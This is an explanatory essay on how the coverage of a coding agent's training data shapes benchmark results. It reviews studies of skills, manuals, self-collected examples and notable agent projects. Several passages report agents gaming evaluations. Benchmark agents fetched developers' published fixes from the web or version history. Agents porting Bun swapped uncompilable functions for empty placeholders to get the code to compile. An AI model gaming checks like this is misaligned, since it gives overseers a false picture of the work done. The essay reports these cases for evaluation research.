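An agent doesn't need to remember a fix from its training data if it can look the fix up. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, includes 90 tasks in which the agent writes missing tests for a project. In July 2026, Scale changed the tasks because newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had started looking for the developers' own fixes. The models downloaded the fixes from the web, searched the project's version history or, when that wasn't possible, read the source files of installed packages.

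Agents can also solve some tasks in older benchmarks without working out the fix themselves. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some models working on SWE-bench Verified found the human fix in the project's history and copied it. In several other tasks, the issue spelled out the fix, including the files to change, so the agent only had to follow instructions.

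A training cutoff does not prevent an agent with web access from copying a fix that the developers published yesterday, even though no model has trained on it. Scores on new and old tasks could then look the same, and a tester might wrongly conclude that coverage no longer matters. The transcript of the run usually reveals copying because it shows the agent opening the page or the old version of the code. It does not reveal that a fix came from memory unless the model mentions this in its reasoning, as with `edit_only`.

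Finding a published fix is often the right thing to do for the user, but it works only if someone else has already had the problem.

### Code and solutions that are harder to memorise

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, as its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there and no model could recite a complete fix. Scale Labs draws the projects for SWE Atlas from SWE-bench Pro and describes them as resistant to contamination because they have strong copyleft licences. These let anyone use the code but require them to share any modified version they distribute on the same terms, which may deter companies from training on it. OpenAI did find some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, so the licences evidently don't deter every company.

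In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. If some of them are broken in the same way as the Pylint task, a model that remembers the fix has the same advantage on them, and a gap between two models' scores is again hard to interpret.

SWE-bench Pro also has tasks from companies' private code, whose fixes models should not have memorised. A lower score on private than on public code would fit the rule of thumb without showing that missing training data was the cause. Private projects often have less documentation and more local conventions, which would make them harder for an agent even if it had never memorised anything.

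Another way to avoid memorised solutions is to write new ones and keep them offline. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025) does this for 12 pieces of AI research. The agent gets a published paper, its code and instructions for a follow-up experiment, and succeeds if its results match those of an expert's unpublished version. One task extends *Reasoning or Reciting?*, the study of arithmetic in unusual bases, to an open model that the original study hadn't covered. The best of 12 agents, Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness, succeeded on about 33% of its attempts. With hints from experts, the best score was still below 44%.

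These agents had plenty of relevant training data, including popular machine-learning libraries and probably some of the papers, but that data didn't include the solutions. Their 33% shows that an agent can sometimes succeed without having seen a solution in training. It doesn't show how much the missing solutions lowered their performance, because there is no matching set of experiments with published solutions. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

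### Rebuilding a program without its source code

MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI and METR, takes almost the opposite approach by using tasks whose solutions are public. Models have probably trained on these solutions, but the tasks are so large that a model would have to recall a lot to solve them from memory alone. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page describes 25 existing programs that agents have to rebuild from scratch, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters and biology tools.

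The agent can't see the original source code or use the internet. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent must write a version that produces exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which it never sees. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Many versions of the Unix calendar program `cal` skip from 2 to 14 September 1752, when Britain changed to the Gregorian calendar. An agent rebuilding one of these versions could learn about the gap from the manual or by running the original for that month. It might also remember the gap from its training data, because programmers have written about it for decades. All three sources lead to the same code, so you can't tell from a passing test which one the agent used.

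When Epoch AI released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model solved any of the largest tasks, but failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule.

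Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, though it may have contributed, and expects agents to do similarly well on code they haven't seen.

The first half of that finding is more useful because it means that agents can rebuild at least some programs without detectable memory of the code. The failures are less informative because famous programs are more likely to be both memorised and large, so an agent could fail on one even if memory helped. Comparing memorised and unmemorised programs of about the same size would be a better way to measure that benefit. A screen for memorised code could also miss vaguer knowledge that would help an agent write its own version, such as how programs of this kind usually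 divide up the work.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard partly separates the two. Agents generally write each program once in Go and once in Ada, a language with much less public code. An agent that remembers a program's Go source code could reuse it almost directly for the Go task but would have to translate it for the Ada task. The leaderboard also includes two of the three programs that Epoch AI keeps private. It covers only the 15 medium and large programs and allows more tokens for most of them, so its scores aren't comparable with those from June.

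MirrorCode doesn't test whether an agent can handle a vague request, because the original program fully specifies what the new one should do. The agents' success is therefore good evidence about large tasks with a complete specification, whether or not anyone has published the solution, but it is little evidence about large tasks whose requirements nobody has written down.

### When the examples are out of date

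A cutoff can also hurt an agent on a task that its training data covers well, if the right answer has changed since. Programmers used to add rows to a table in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, with the `append` method. The developers began phasing it out in January 2022 and removed it in April 2023, recommending `concat` instead. The original GPT-4 had a cutoff of September 2021, so its training data included years of tutorials that use `append` but no warning against it.

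The formula from McCoy and colleagues' work on ciphers explains why this kind of error can persist even when the training data includes the new version's manual. A model tends to produce the code that is most likely as text, and old examples may outnumber new ones for years. Coverage is then misleading, and a count of relevant documents doesn't reveal the problem because it includes every old tutorial.

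An agent will usually catch the pandas error, because the program stops and reports that the table has no attribute `append`. Changes that produce no error are more dangerous. Before version 2 of NumPy, a numerical library, adding an ordinary Python decimal to a single 32-bit NumPy number gave a 64-bit result. Now it gives a 32-bit result, with about half as many correct digits. Code written in the old style still runs, and its results look plausible. To notice the problem, an agent needs either a test that checks the later digits or access to the current documentation and a reason to read it.

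## Supplying the examples that training lacked

An agent that can read the current NumPy manual depends less on the outdated examples in its training data. Researchers have tested the effect of such help by keeping the model and tasks the same, supplying information the model may lack, and measuring how much the pass rate changes. This is the nearest thing to a causal test of coverage in agents, because the researchers decide which runs get the information. A gain alone doesn't confirm the rule of thumb, though, since a good manual can also help with familiar tasks. If the rule holds, the same help should make more difference where coverage is thin, and only some of the experiments allow that comparison.

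### A manual and a compiler for Idris

Idris is a functional programming language with very exact types. A type can state that a list has three items, for example, and the compiler rejects any program that might produce a list of another length. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) gave GPT-5 all 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a site where people practise programming. GPT-5 solved 22 of them (39%) from the instructions and some starter code. Exercism also sets 50 of these exercises in Python and 47 in Erlang, and GPT-5 solved 45 of the Python versions and 35 of the Erlang versions. Erlang has about 15 times as many GitHub repositories as Idris.

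They then tried several kinds of help separately on the exercises GPT-5 had failed.

| Help | Exercises solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests from Exercism, one round | 27 |
| Failed tests from Exercism, five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to common Idris errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| The official Idris manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

(The gains listed in the paper imply a starting score of 23, which makes no difference to the argument.)

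The compiler helped so much because most of GPT-5's mistakes were superficial. Its first attempts produced 123 errors about names that Idris didn't recognise and 111 about names with more than one possible definition, but only 11 type mismatches. That last figure may be too low, since a compiler can't properly check the types of code whose names it doesn't recognise. In one exercise, the program has to choose a reply depending on whether a remark is a question, a shout or both. GPT-5's first version didn't compile. It ended with `| otherwise = "Whatever."`, as you'd write the final case in Haskell, a better-known relative of Idris. After five rounds, GPT-5 had replaced this with a chain of `if` and `else` and passed every test. McCoy and colleagues' argument about likely text predicts this kind of mistake, because the Haskell line is far more common.

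Better information explains only part of the rise from 34 to 54. GPT-5 apparently had one attempt with the manual and up to 20 with the compiler, and Li and Krishnamachari didn't test 20 attempts without error messages. Extra attempts alone probably wouldn't have been enough, since GPT-5 solved no more exercises after five rounds of failed tests than after one. But it also saw which local tests it had failed, and these were probably the same tests that decided whether an exercise counted as solved. GPT-5 didn't get 20 rounds in Python, so its final 96% in Idris isn't comparable with its 90% in Python.

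Li and Krishnamachari acknowledge that the training data may have included solutions to some of the exercises. In their paper's sample prompt, the starter code is already a complete solution. Their script saved GPT-5's answers in the files that held the starter code, so the sample may come from a later run. If the first run included prompts that also contained solutions, the score of 22 is too high.

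Even so, GPT-5 must have been able to work out the algorithms for nearly all of these exercises from the start, because an error message about an undefined name doesn't reveal an algorithm. GPT-5 mostly lacked the ability to express them in Idris, and that gap is much easier to fill than a missing algorithm.

### Do thinly covered fields gain most from written procedures?

Agents in many fields can get help from skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. The agent sees a short description of each skill and can open the rest if it seems useful. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, most of which they estimated would take a specialist one to four hours. Skills that experts had chosen for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.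 All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The best-performing combination, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, went from 51.5% to 67.3%.

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields whose specialised procedures are rare in pre-training data, and least in fields that the data covers well. The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, gives the gain as a share of the failure rate without skills.

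| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
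| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Only mathematics gained fewer points than software engineering, so the prediction that software engineering would gain least is nearly right by that measure. But as a share of failures, software engineering's gain is level with those of finance and mathematics. Without skills, agents did worst in finance, so if missing procedures were the main problem there, finance should have been one of the fields that gained most.

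Natural science fits even less well. It gained the most by either measure, yet agents were already better at it than at software engineering. It also isn't obviously short of public text. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 216,938 skills, 90,084 of which came from research papers, mostly in open-access biology and medicine journals. Papers often omit practical details, such as which settings to start from, so scientific procedures may still be thinly covered. Nobody has measured this, and Li and colleagues inferred their explanation from the scores without counting training text.

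Each field also contains few tasks. One task in detecting network intrusions went from 0% to 81.5% with skills. If it is one of the seven cybersecurity tasks, it accounts for 11.6 points of that field's 18.9-point gain. The benchmark's designers also wanted tasks that skills would make significantly easier, and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. That is reasonable for a test of how well agents use skills, but it makes the average gain of 16.6 points a poor guide to how much skills would help on an arbitrary task.

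Li and colleagues looked at the ten tasks that improved most to see what the skills had supplied. The useful parts included scripts with sensible default settings, warnings about quirks in data sources, and the exact file formats that the tests checked. You'd expect training data to lack such scripts and warnings in a poorly covered field. A file format required by a particular test is more like the function name in the Pylint task, which an agent couldn't work out from the request. The benchmark's rules forbid skills that give away the solution to a specific task, but it can be hard to tell a convention from a hint.

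The most comprehensive documentation helped least, adding 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Li and colleagues note that they had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length.

### An independent test in software engineering

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 98 public software engineering skills, paired each with a real project, and had a model write ten requirements that called for the skill. Four agents, built on Kimi K2.6 and two fairly small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every requirement with and without the skill. On average, they passed 76.6% of the checks without the skills and 76.9% with them.

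In 69% of the pairs, the agent got identical results with and without the skill. Many of these runs failed the same checks both times, so the agents still had room to improve. Either the skills didn't contain what the agents were missing, or the agents didn't use it.

Han and colleagues classify four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no significant effect. Some of these six effects may be due to chance, since testing 98 skills at a 5% significance threshold would produce up to about five false positives on average. The strongest evidence for a real effect comes from a skill for Viper, a popular Go library that reads configuration settings. The skill raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains for all four agents and on nine of the ten requirements. Without it, agents wrote their own configuration code in half the runs, even though the requirements assumed they would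 use Viper. The models had very likely learned about Viper in training, so the skill probably helped by prompting them to use it.

The most harmful skill, on Python's `asyncio` library, lowered scores by 17.0 points. Agents followed templates in the skills even where the task instructions differed, for example by putting files in the wrong place. An example in a prompt, much like one in training data, can mislead an agent because it is close to the right answer but doesn't match it.

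The negligible average gain fits the idea that training data covers software engineering too well for written procedures to add much, but it can't confirm this because Han and colleagues tested no poorly covered field for comparison. The gap between their 0.3-point gain and the 11.6-point gain for software in SkillsBench probably has more to do with how the two groups chose and scored tasks. SkillsBench gives credit for a task only if every check passes, while Han and colleagues give partial credit.

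### When the agent has to find the right instructions

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most tests of skills give the agent the right skill for the task. In normal use, the agent has to choose from the installed skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the SkillsBench tasks progressively more realistic, first by adding distracting skills and then by having agents search a collection of about 34,000. Pass rates fell at each stage. When the expert-written skills were removed from the collection, agents did little better than with no skills. They could find general advice but struggled to adapt it to the task.

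Skills can do harm even when an agent doesn't open them. *The Regression Tax* (2026) describes an agent that correctly calculated 37.708% when it had no skills, but answered 38.757% with any of three skill libraries installed. It hadn't opened any of the skills, so the only change was the list of skill descriptions in its prompt. Their wording suggested an adjustment that the task didn't need.

An undocumented deployment tool has no library of thousands of skills, so its owners are more likely to write one file of instructions and put it in the project. Over 60,000 public repositories have such a file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which tells agents how the project is organised and how to build and test it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help, using 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers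 had written one and 300 older tasks from well-known projects that had none.

Files that the agents generated lowered success by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files also increased costs by 20% or more, because agents ran more tests and read more files.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner. A capable agent can quickly find most of what an overview contains by searching the project itself.

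Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the models' familiarity with Python and its tools may have cancelled out any benefit from the files, and that rarer languages are worth testing. The study's design also limited how much the files could help. Many of the original requests were vague, so a model rewrote them into detailed specifications before the agents started. These specifications would probably have included even facts that could matter a great deal, such as the required order of two settings in the deployment tool. The tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it followed the project's conventions.

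Results on cost are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that another 2026 study found that context files made Codex agents more efficient but did not control for how the files reached the agent.

### Instructions that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues found that three agents did worse on the SkillsBench tasks with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Their scores fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points, whereas experts' skills had raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In one session, the agent looked at a task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh session then tried to solve the task with those skills. Sometimes the second session never found the skills, or it found them and followed advice that was confidently stated but wrong.

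GPT-5's guide to Idris errors was also self-written, but it raised the score from 22 exercises to 30. GPT-5 had based it on real error messages from its first attempts, whereas the skills contained only what the agent already believed about the task and whatever it noticed while looking around. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the difference in results makes sense, because the compiler's output gave GPT-5 information it didn't already have.

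### Collecting successful runs

An agent can also get new information by attempting tasks and keeping a record of what worked. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent started with a few human-written examples of complete runs. Whenever it succeeded at a practice task, it added that run to the collection. At each step of a new task, it retrieved the six or ten most similar examples, depending on the environment, and put them in its prompt.

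The experiments used three environments. In ALFWorld, the agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects in a simulated house. In InterCode-SQL, it answers questions by querying a database. In Wordcraft, it combines elements to make new ones.

| | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples at the start | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Success with those examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
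| Practice tasks attempted | 3,500 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Success after all the practice tasks | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Success with the more useful runs selected | 93% | 82% | 69% |

In all three environments, most of the gain came from the first quarter of the practice tasks. In ALFWorld, the first 100 tasks added 11 points and the next 3,400 added only 5, so each early task added about 75 times as much as a later one, on average. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the agent retrieving each new example less often as the collection grows. There is also a limit to how closely an example can match a new task. ALFWorld has six types of task, so a few good runs of each already cover most of what the agent will face.

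The agent's performance doesn't improve smoothly as runs are added. Five repetitions on the same tasks gave noticeably different results, and some added runs made the agent worse. Selecting the more useful runs helped because a run can succeed despite a bad decision, which the agent may then copy.

The agent gained least in SQL, which is much better documented than the other two environments. This fits the rule of thumb, but SQL also had less room for improvement than Wordcraft. As a share of the failures left to fix, the agent's gain before selection was 16% in SQL, 20% in Wordcraft and 59% in ALFWorld. The difference between SQL and Wordcraft is too small to support the rule. In ALFWorld, the agent got no list of the commands it could use and had to learn them from the examples, which explains the larger gain there without the rule.

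Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, come closer to separating the effect of showing an agent the interface from the effect of showing it the procedure. They tested agents in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps where an agent writes code to do things such as send emails and make payments. Giving the agent one fixed, hand-written example raised its success rate by 13 percentage points, and replacing that example with a solved task similar to the new one added another 16. The first gain could come largely from seeing how to operate the apps, while the second more plausibly comes from seeing how to do that kind of task.

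This result is far better than the near-zero effect of three worked examples in the esoteric languages. An agent that needs to pay a friend in AppWorld can reuse most of a run that paid someone else, but a Brainfuck program that reverses a line is little help in writing one that adds two numbers. Examples seem to help most when they are nearly identical to the task, so they are more useful for repeated work than for new work.

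### Training on the examples

Gupta and colleagues estimate that each additional full run included in the prompt as an example adds about 100,000 tokens to a task, because the agent rereads it at every step. Short excerpts chosen for each step use far fewer tokens and still help.

Alternatively, the model can be trained on the runs, as Sarukkai and colleagues did with the selected runs from their best collections. The trained agent succeeded on 96% of ALFWorld tasks, 79% of SQL tasks and 74% of Wordcraft tasks, compared with 93%, 82% and 69% for an agent that had the runs in its prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that, with well-chosen examples, an agent without extra training could compete with most agents that others had trained for AppWorld. In these environments, having good examples mattered more than whether they came from training or the prompt.

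Earlier systems such as Synatra and AgentTrek turned online tutorials into practice runs for agents. This can turn a description of a task into something closer to a demonstration, but only if a tutorial already exists. MultiPL-T, the method Cassano and colleagues used to make training data for rarer programming languages, can be applied more widely because it translates code from common languages. It also needs tests to catch mistranslated programs, which would teach the model mistakes.

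### Why these remedies need a reliable sign of failure

Li and Krishnamachari had no experience with Idris, so they couldn't have corrected GPT-5's programs themselves and relied on the compiler to identify errors. According to ITPro, Krishnamachari thinks the approach could improve AI output wherever people can provide "clear and correct feedback", for example in 3D models of buildings. Software can check whether a staircase meets the floor above it, but it can't as easily check whether the building is pleasant to work in.

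Collecting runs has the same requirement. Sarukkai and colleagues' environments report whether each task succeeded, and Gupta and colleagues used a program that checks solutions. If the check is unreliable, the collection fills up with bad examples, and this happens fastest on the tasks where an agent most needs good ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a check accepts every correct run and also 20% of incorrect ones. On a familiar task that the agent gets right 80% of the time, the share of bad runs in the collection is

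0.2 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

On an unfamiliar task that it gets right 20% of the time, the share is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 44%.

The check is equally good in both cases, but nearly half the examples for the unfamiliar task are wrong. An agent trained on these examples may fail more often, which would make the next batch worse.

Written instructions don't need a check while the agent is working, but someone has to test whether they help. The public skills for software engineering looked useful enough to publish, but Han and colleagues found, after thousands of paired runs, that most made no measurable difference.

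A trial run of the company's deployment tool might catch a misspelt setting, which the agent could then fix the way GPT-5 fixed its Idris code. But if two settings are in the wrong order and the service fails only under heavy traffic a week later, the agent gets no error message, and twenty more attempts won't help. Someone who has read the old email thread can prevent the failure by adding one line to the instruction file, but they have to know the line is needed, because the agent can't tell them.

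## Cases that fit the rule and cases that break it

Experiments that add manuals or examples mostly use sets of short tasks. People arguing about the rule of thumb more often cite single cases, such as an agent that built something enormous or one that failed at something trivial. This table sorts eight such cases by how much public text covers the task and how well the agents did.

| | Agents succeeded | Agents failed |
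|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Building a C compiler (early 2026); translating the program Bun from Zig into Rust (May 2026) | Playing the game NetHack (2024); meeting the standards of two mature software projects (2025); making 12 small fixes to popular Python projects (models up to late 2025) |
| Poorly documented | Working out the rules of unfamiliar games (September 2026) | Running code from little-known research projects (2024); helping with an unusual program called nanochat (October 2025) |

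Four of the eight cases fit the rule and four break it, but the count means little because people remember cases that surprised them. The dates matter more, because every failure in the table involves models from 2025 or earlier and every success involves a model from 2026. The cases alone therefore can't show whether an agent failed because few people had written about the task or because it ran on an older model.

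### A compiler built from textbook parts

Few large programming projects are better covered in training data than compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a processor can run. Students build small compilers at university, and the source code of the two best-known C compilers, GCC and Clang, is public.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described setting 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

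*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) examines a C compiler written by AI agents. Lattner, who created LLVM and the Clang compiler built on it, found a classic design from the first major commit onwards, with parts that any LLVM developer would recognise. For example, one instruction has the same name as its LLVM equivalent, GetElementPtr. Lattner has no doubt that the training data included LLVM and GCC, and thinks the agents effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation" and saw nothing novel in it.

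That fits the rule, but coverage can't be the whole explanation. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project. The textbooks and GCC's source code were public long before any of these models existed, so something other than the amount of public text about compilers must have changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

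The compiler's remaining faults don't match gaps in coverage either. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this stage. GCC evidently can meet the limit, and its source code is public. The agents' compiler also produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off, although compiler textbooks devote long chapters to optimisation.

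Carlini writes that most of his own effort went into the tests and the feedback. His account of compiling Linux shows why. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test, but Linux was one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and the agents' compiler a random selection of the rest. If Linux then worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it didn't, the test harness could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again. Suppose, with a made-up number, that one file out of 4,096 triggers the bug. Halving the suspects each time finds it in 12 builds. (Some pairs of files failed only in combination, which took a further search.)

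This method needs a finished compiler to compare with, which exists only because people had already solved the problem. The compiler project therefore had good coverage and good feedback for the same reason, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. Lattner offers both explanations, saying that language models produce solutions close to the centre of what people have written and that they excel when success is easy to measure. He thought several of the compiler's design choices looked like attempts to pass the tests rather than general solutions, and he expects it to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

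### A port with its specification in the folder

The agents in the compiler project took the design from their training, while the agents that translated Bun from Zig to Rust worked from an existing design. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a young language with far less public code than Rust, and it had grown to 535,496 lines. It kept having memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler rejects, but rewriting it by hand would have taken too long.

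Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents did it in May 2026:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Agents went through the Zig code and worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires a program to make explicit.
3. After a trial with three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for faults in it and one applied their corrections.
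4. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Finally, they worked through the failures in Bun's existing test suite, which makes well over a million individual checks. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did.

The whole suite passed after 11 days, with up to 64 agents running at a time on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He is not neutral, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But the new version is in use. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun.

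Nobody had written Bun in Rust before, so the agents can't have memorised the solution. They may well have trained on the Zig version, which is public, but they could also read all of it as they worked. Like MirrorCode, where agents rebuild an existing program, the port shows what an agent can do with a complete specification. It is weaker evidence that agents could invent a program like Bun, because much of the year Sumner spent on the first version went into deciding what it should do.

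The port also needed supervision, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and correcting the process. When he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, so he had to add a rule that made the reviewers reject such workarounds.

The finished port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's `assert(f())` always runs the function `f`, while Rust's `debug_assert!(f())` runs it in test builds but skips it in the version that users get. One such line in Bun also registered a file that the development server needs to reload. The translated line looked right, compiled and worked in test builds, but the released version never registered the file. As in the old NumPy examples, a familiar form hid a change in meaning, and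 more than a million checks didn't catch it.

### Working code that a project wouldn't accept

Bun's maintainers decided for themselves whether to accept the agents' work. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 shows how much that can change a result. METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large, mature and thoroughly documented open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

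METR then reviewed 15 runs by hand and judged none ready to merge into the project. Only four had passed the tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or types. METR estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each, so the agent had done a good part of the work.

One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version begins with three checks that the inputs have the right type, while the maintainers' version has none. The request linked to a related function in the same project, which has about 8 million lines of code, so the agent could have found many examples of how its developers write such functions.

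A shortage of public text therefore probably didn't cause these failures. More likely, the written request covered only what the function should do, while the project also expected tests, documentation and a particular style. A maintainer knows that these matter. The agent could have learned this from the project, but no check failed when it missed them.

The study is small, and the 38% has a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the code. METR used a basic harness and suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples could have narrowed the gap. The model dates from early 2025, so the result is stronger evidence that tests miss part of the job than that current agents can't do that part.

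### Twelve small fixes that 19 agents missed

Some failures on SWE-bench Verified are even odder. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents, the strongest of which used Claude Opus 4.5, on the benchmark's 500 tasks. Each agent had one run per task, and 55 tasks were not solved by any agent. For 12 of those 55, the developers' own fix had changed at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that the work would take less than an hour.

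One of the 12 concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, it doubles a figure's dots per inch. If a program saves the figure and loads it again, Matplotlib treats the doubled value as the original and doubles it again, so 200 becomes 400 and then 800. The developers fixed this with three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it edited four other files to try to prevent the doubling altogether.

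If Mehtiyev and Assunção are right, thin training-data coverage explains one of the 12 failures. They report that the best agent located the file the developers had changed on all 12 tasks, but on ten it then changed the wrong part of the program or misjudged how far the fix should reach. They attribute one of the other two failures to an agent abandoning a correct fix, and the other to missing knowledge about the typesetting language TeX.

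Faulty tests could explain some of the rest. The 12 tasks, which 19 agents failed, are the kind that OpenAI selected for its audit of this benchmark. If they have serious faults as often as the audited tasks did, about seven of them are faulty. Two details in the study fit this explanation. A fix had to pass about twice as many tests in the 12 tasks as in similarly small tasks that every agent solved, although the difference was no longer significant among the very smallest patches. In one Django task, the agent seems to have made the fix that the issue suggested, whereas the developers had redesigned the code.

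These failures break the rule under either explanation. Django and Matplotlib are among the most heavily documented Python projects, and models have memorised some of the fixes in this benchmark. But the researchers chose these 12 tasks because every agent had failed them, so this sample doesn't show how often an agent fails at a small task in a familiar project.

### Knowing about a game and playing it

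Language models have done poorly at NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, even though players have described its monsters, objects and strategies on a large public wiki that any model has probably trained on. In *BALROG* (2024), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues had language models play NetHack and several other games. The best model of the time scored under 2% on a measure of NetHack progress.

The models often failed to apply what they knew about the game. When asked separately, they could explain that leaving the dungeon at the start ends the game and that eating rotten food can be fatal, but they did both while playing. A player has to recognize from a screen of symbols the situations that a guide describes in words. A game can also last tens of thousands of moves, and one mistake can end it for good. These scores illustrate the gap between knowing and doing, but they come from 2024 models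 and don't show how an agent from late 2026 would play.

### Research code that few people have used

Two failures fit the rule. The first is from *SUPER* (2024), which tested whether agents could run experiments with other researchers' code. GitHub users bookmark projects they like by giving them stars. The research repositories used for the test's 45 tasks had a median of 14 stars, compared with 12,557 for the projects in SWE-bench. A typical task was to install the software, connect it to a new dataset, train a small model and report its accuracy. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, got 16.3% of the answers right.

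The low total owes a lot to the number of steps. The researchers also cut the experts' solutions into 152 smaller problems, about 3.4 per task, and the best agent scored 46.1% on those. If a task consisted of 3.4 independent problems at that rate, the agent would complete 0.461³·⁴, or about 7%, of the tasks. It did better than that, partly because the scoring gives credit for partly correct answers. So the low total needs no explanation beyond the failure rate on single steps, which varied a lot:

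| Kind of step | Lines of code in the expert's solution | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Make the code run without a graphics processor | 5.1 | 73% |
| Fix an error | 5.8 | 61% |
| Install compatible versions of libraries | 4.1 | 54% |
| Run the experiment and report the result | 6.5 | 43% |
| Configure the experiment | 8.2 | 38% |
| Load and adapt the data | 22.7 | 27% |

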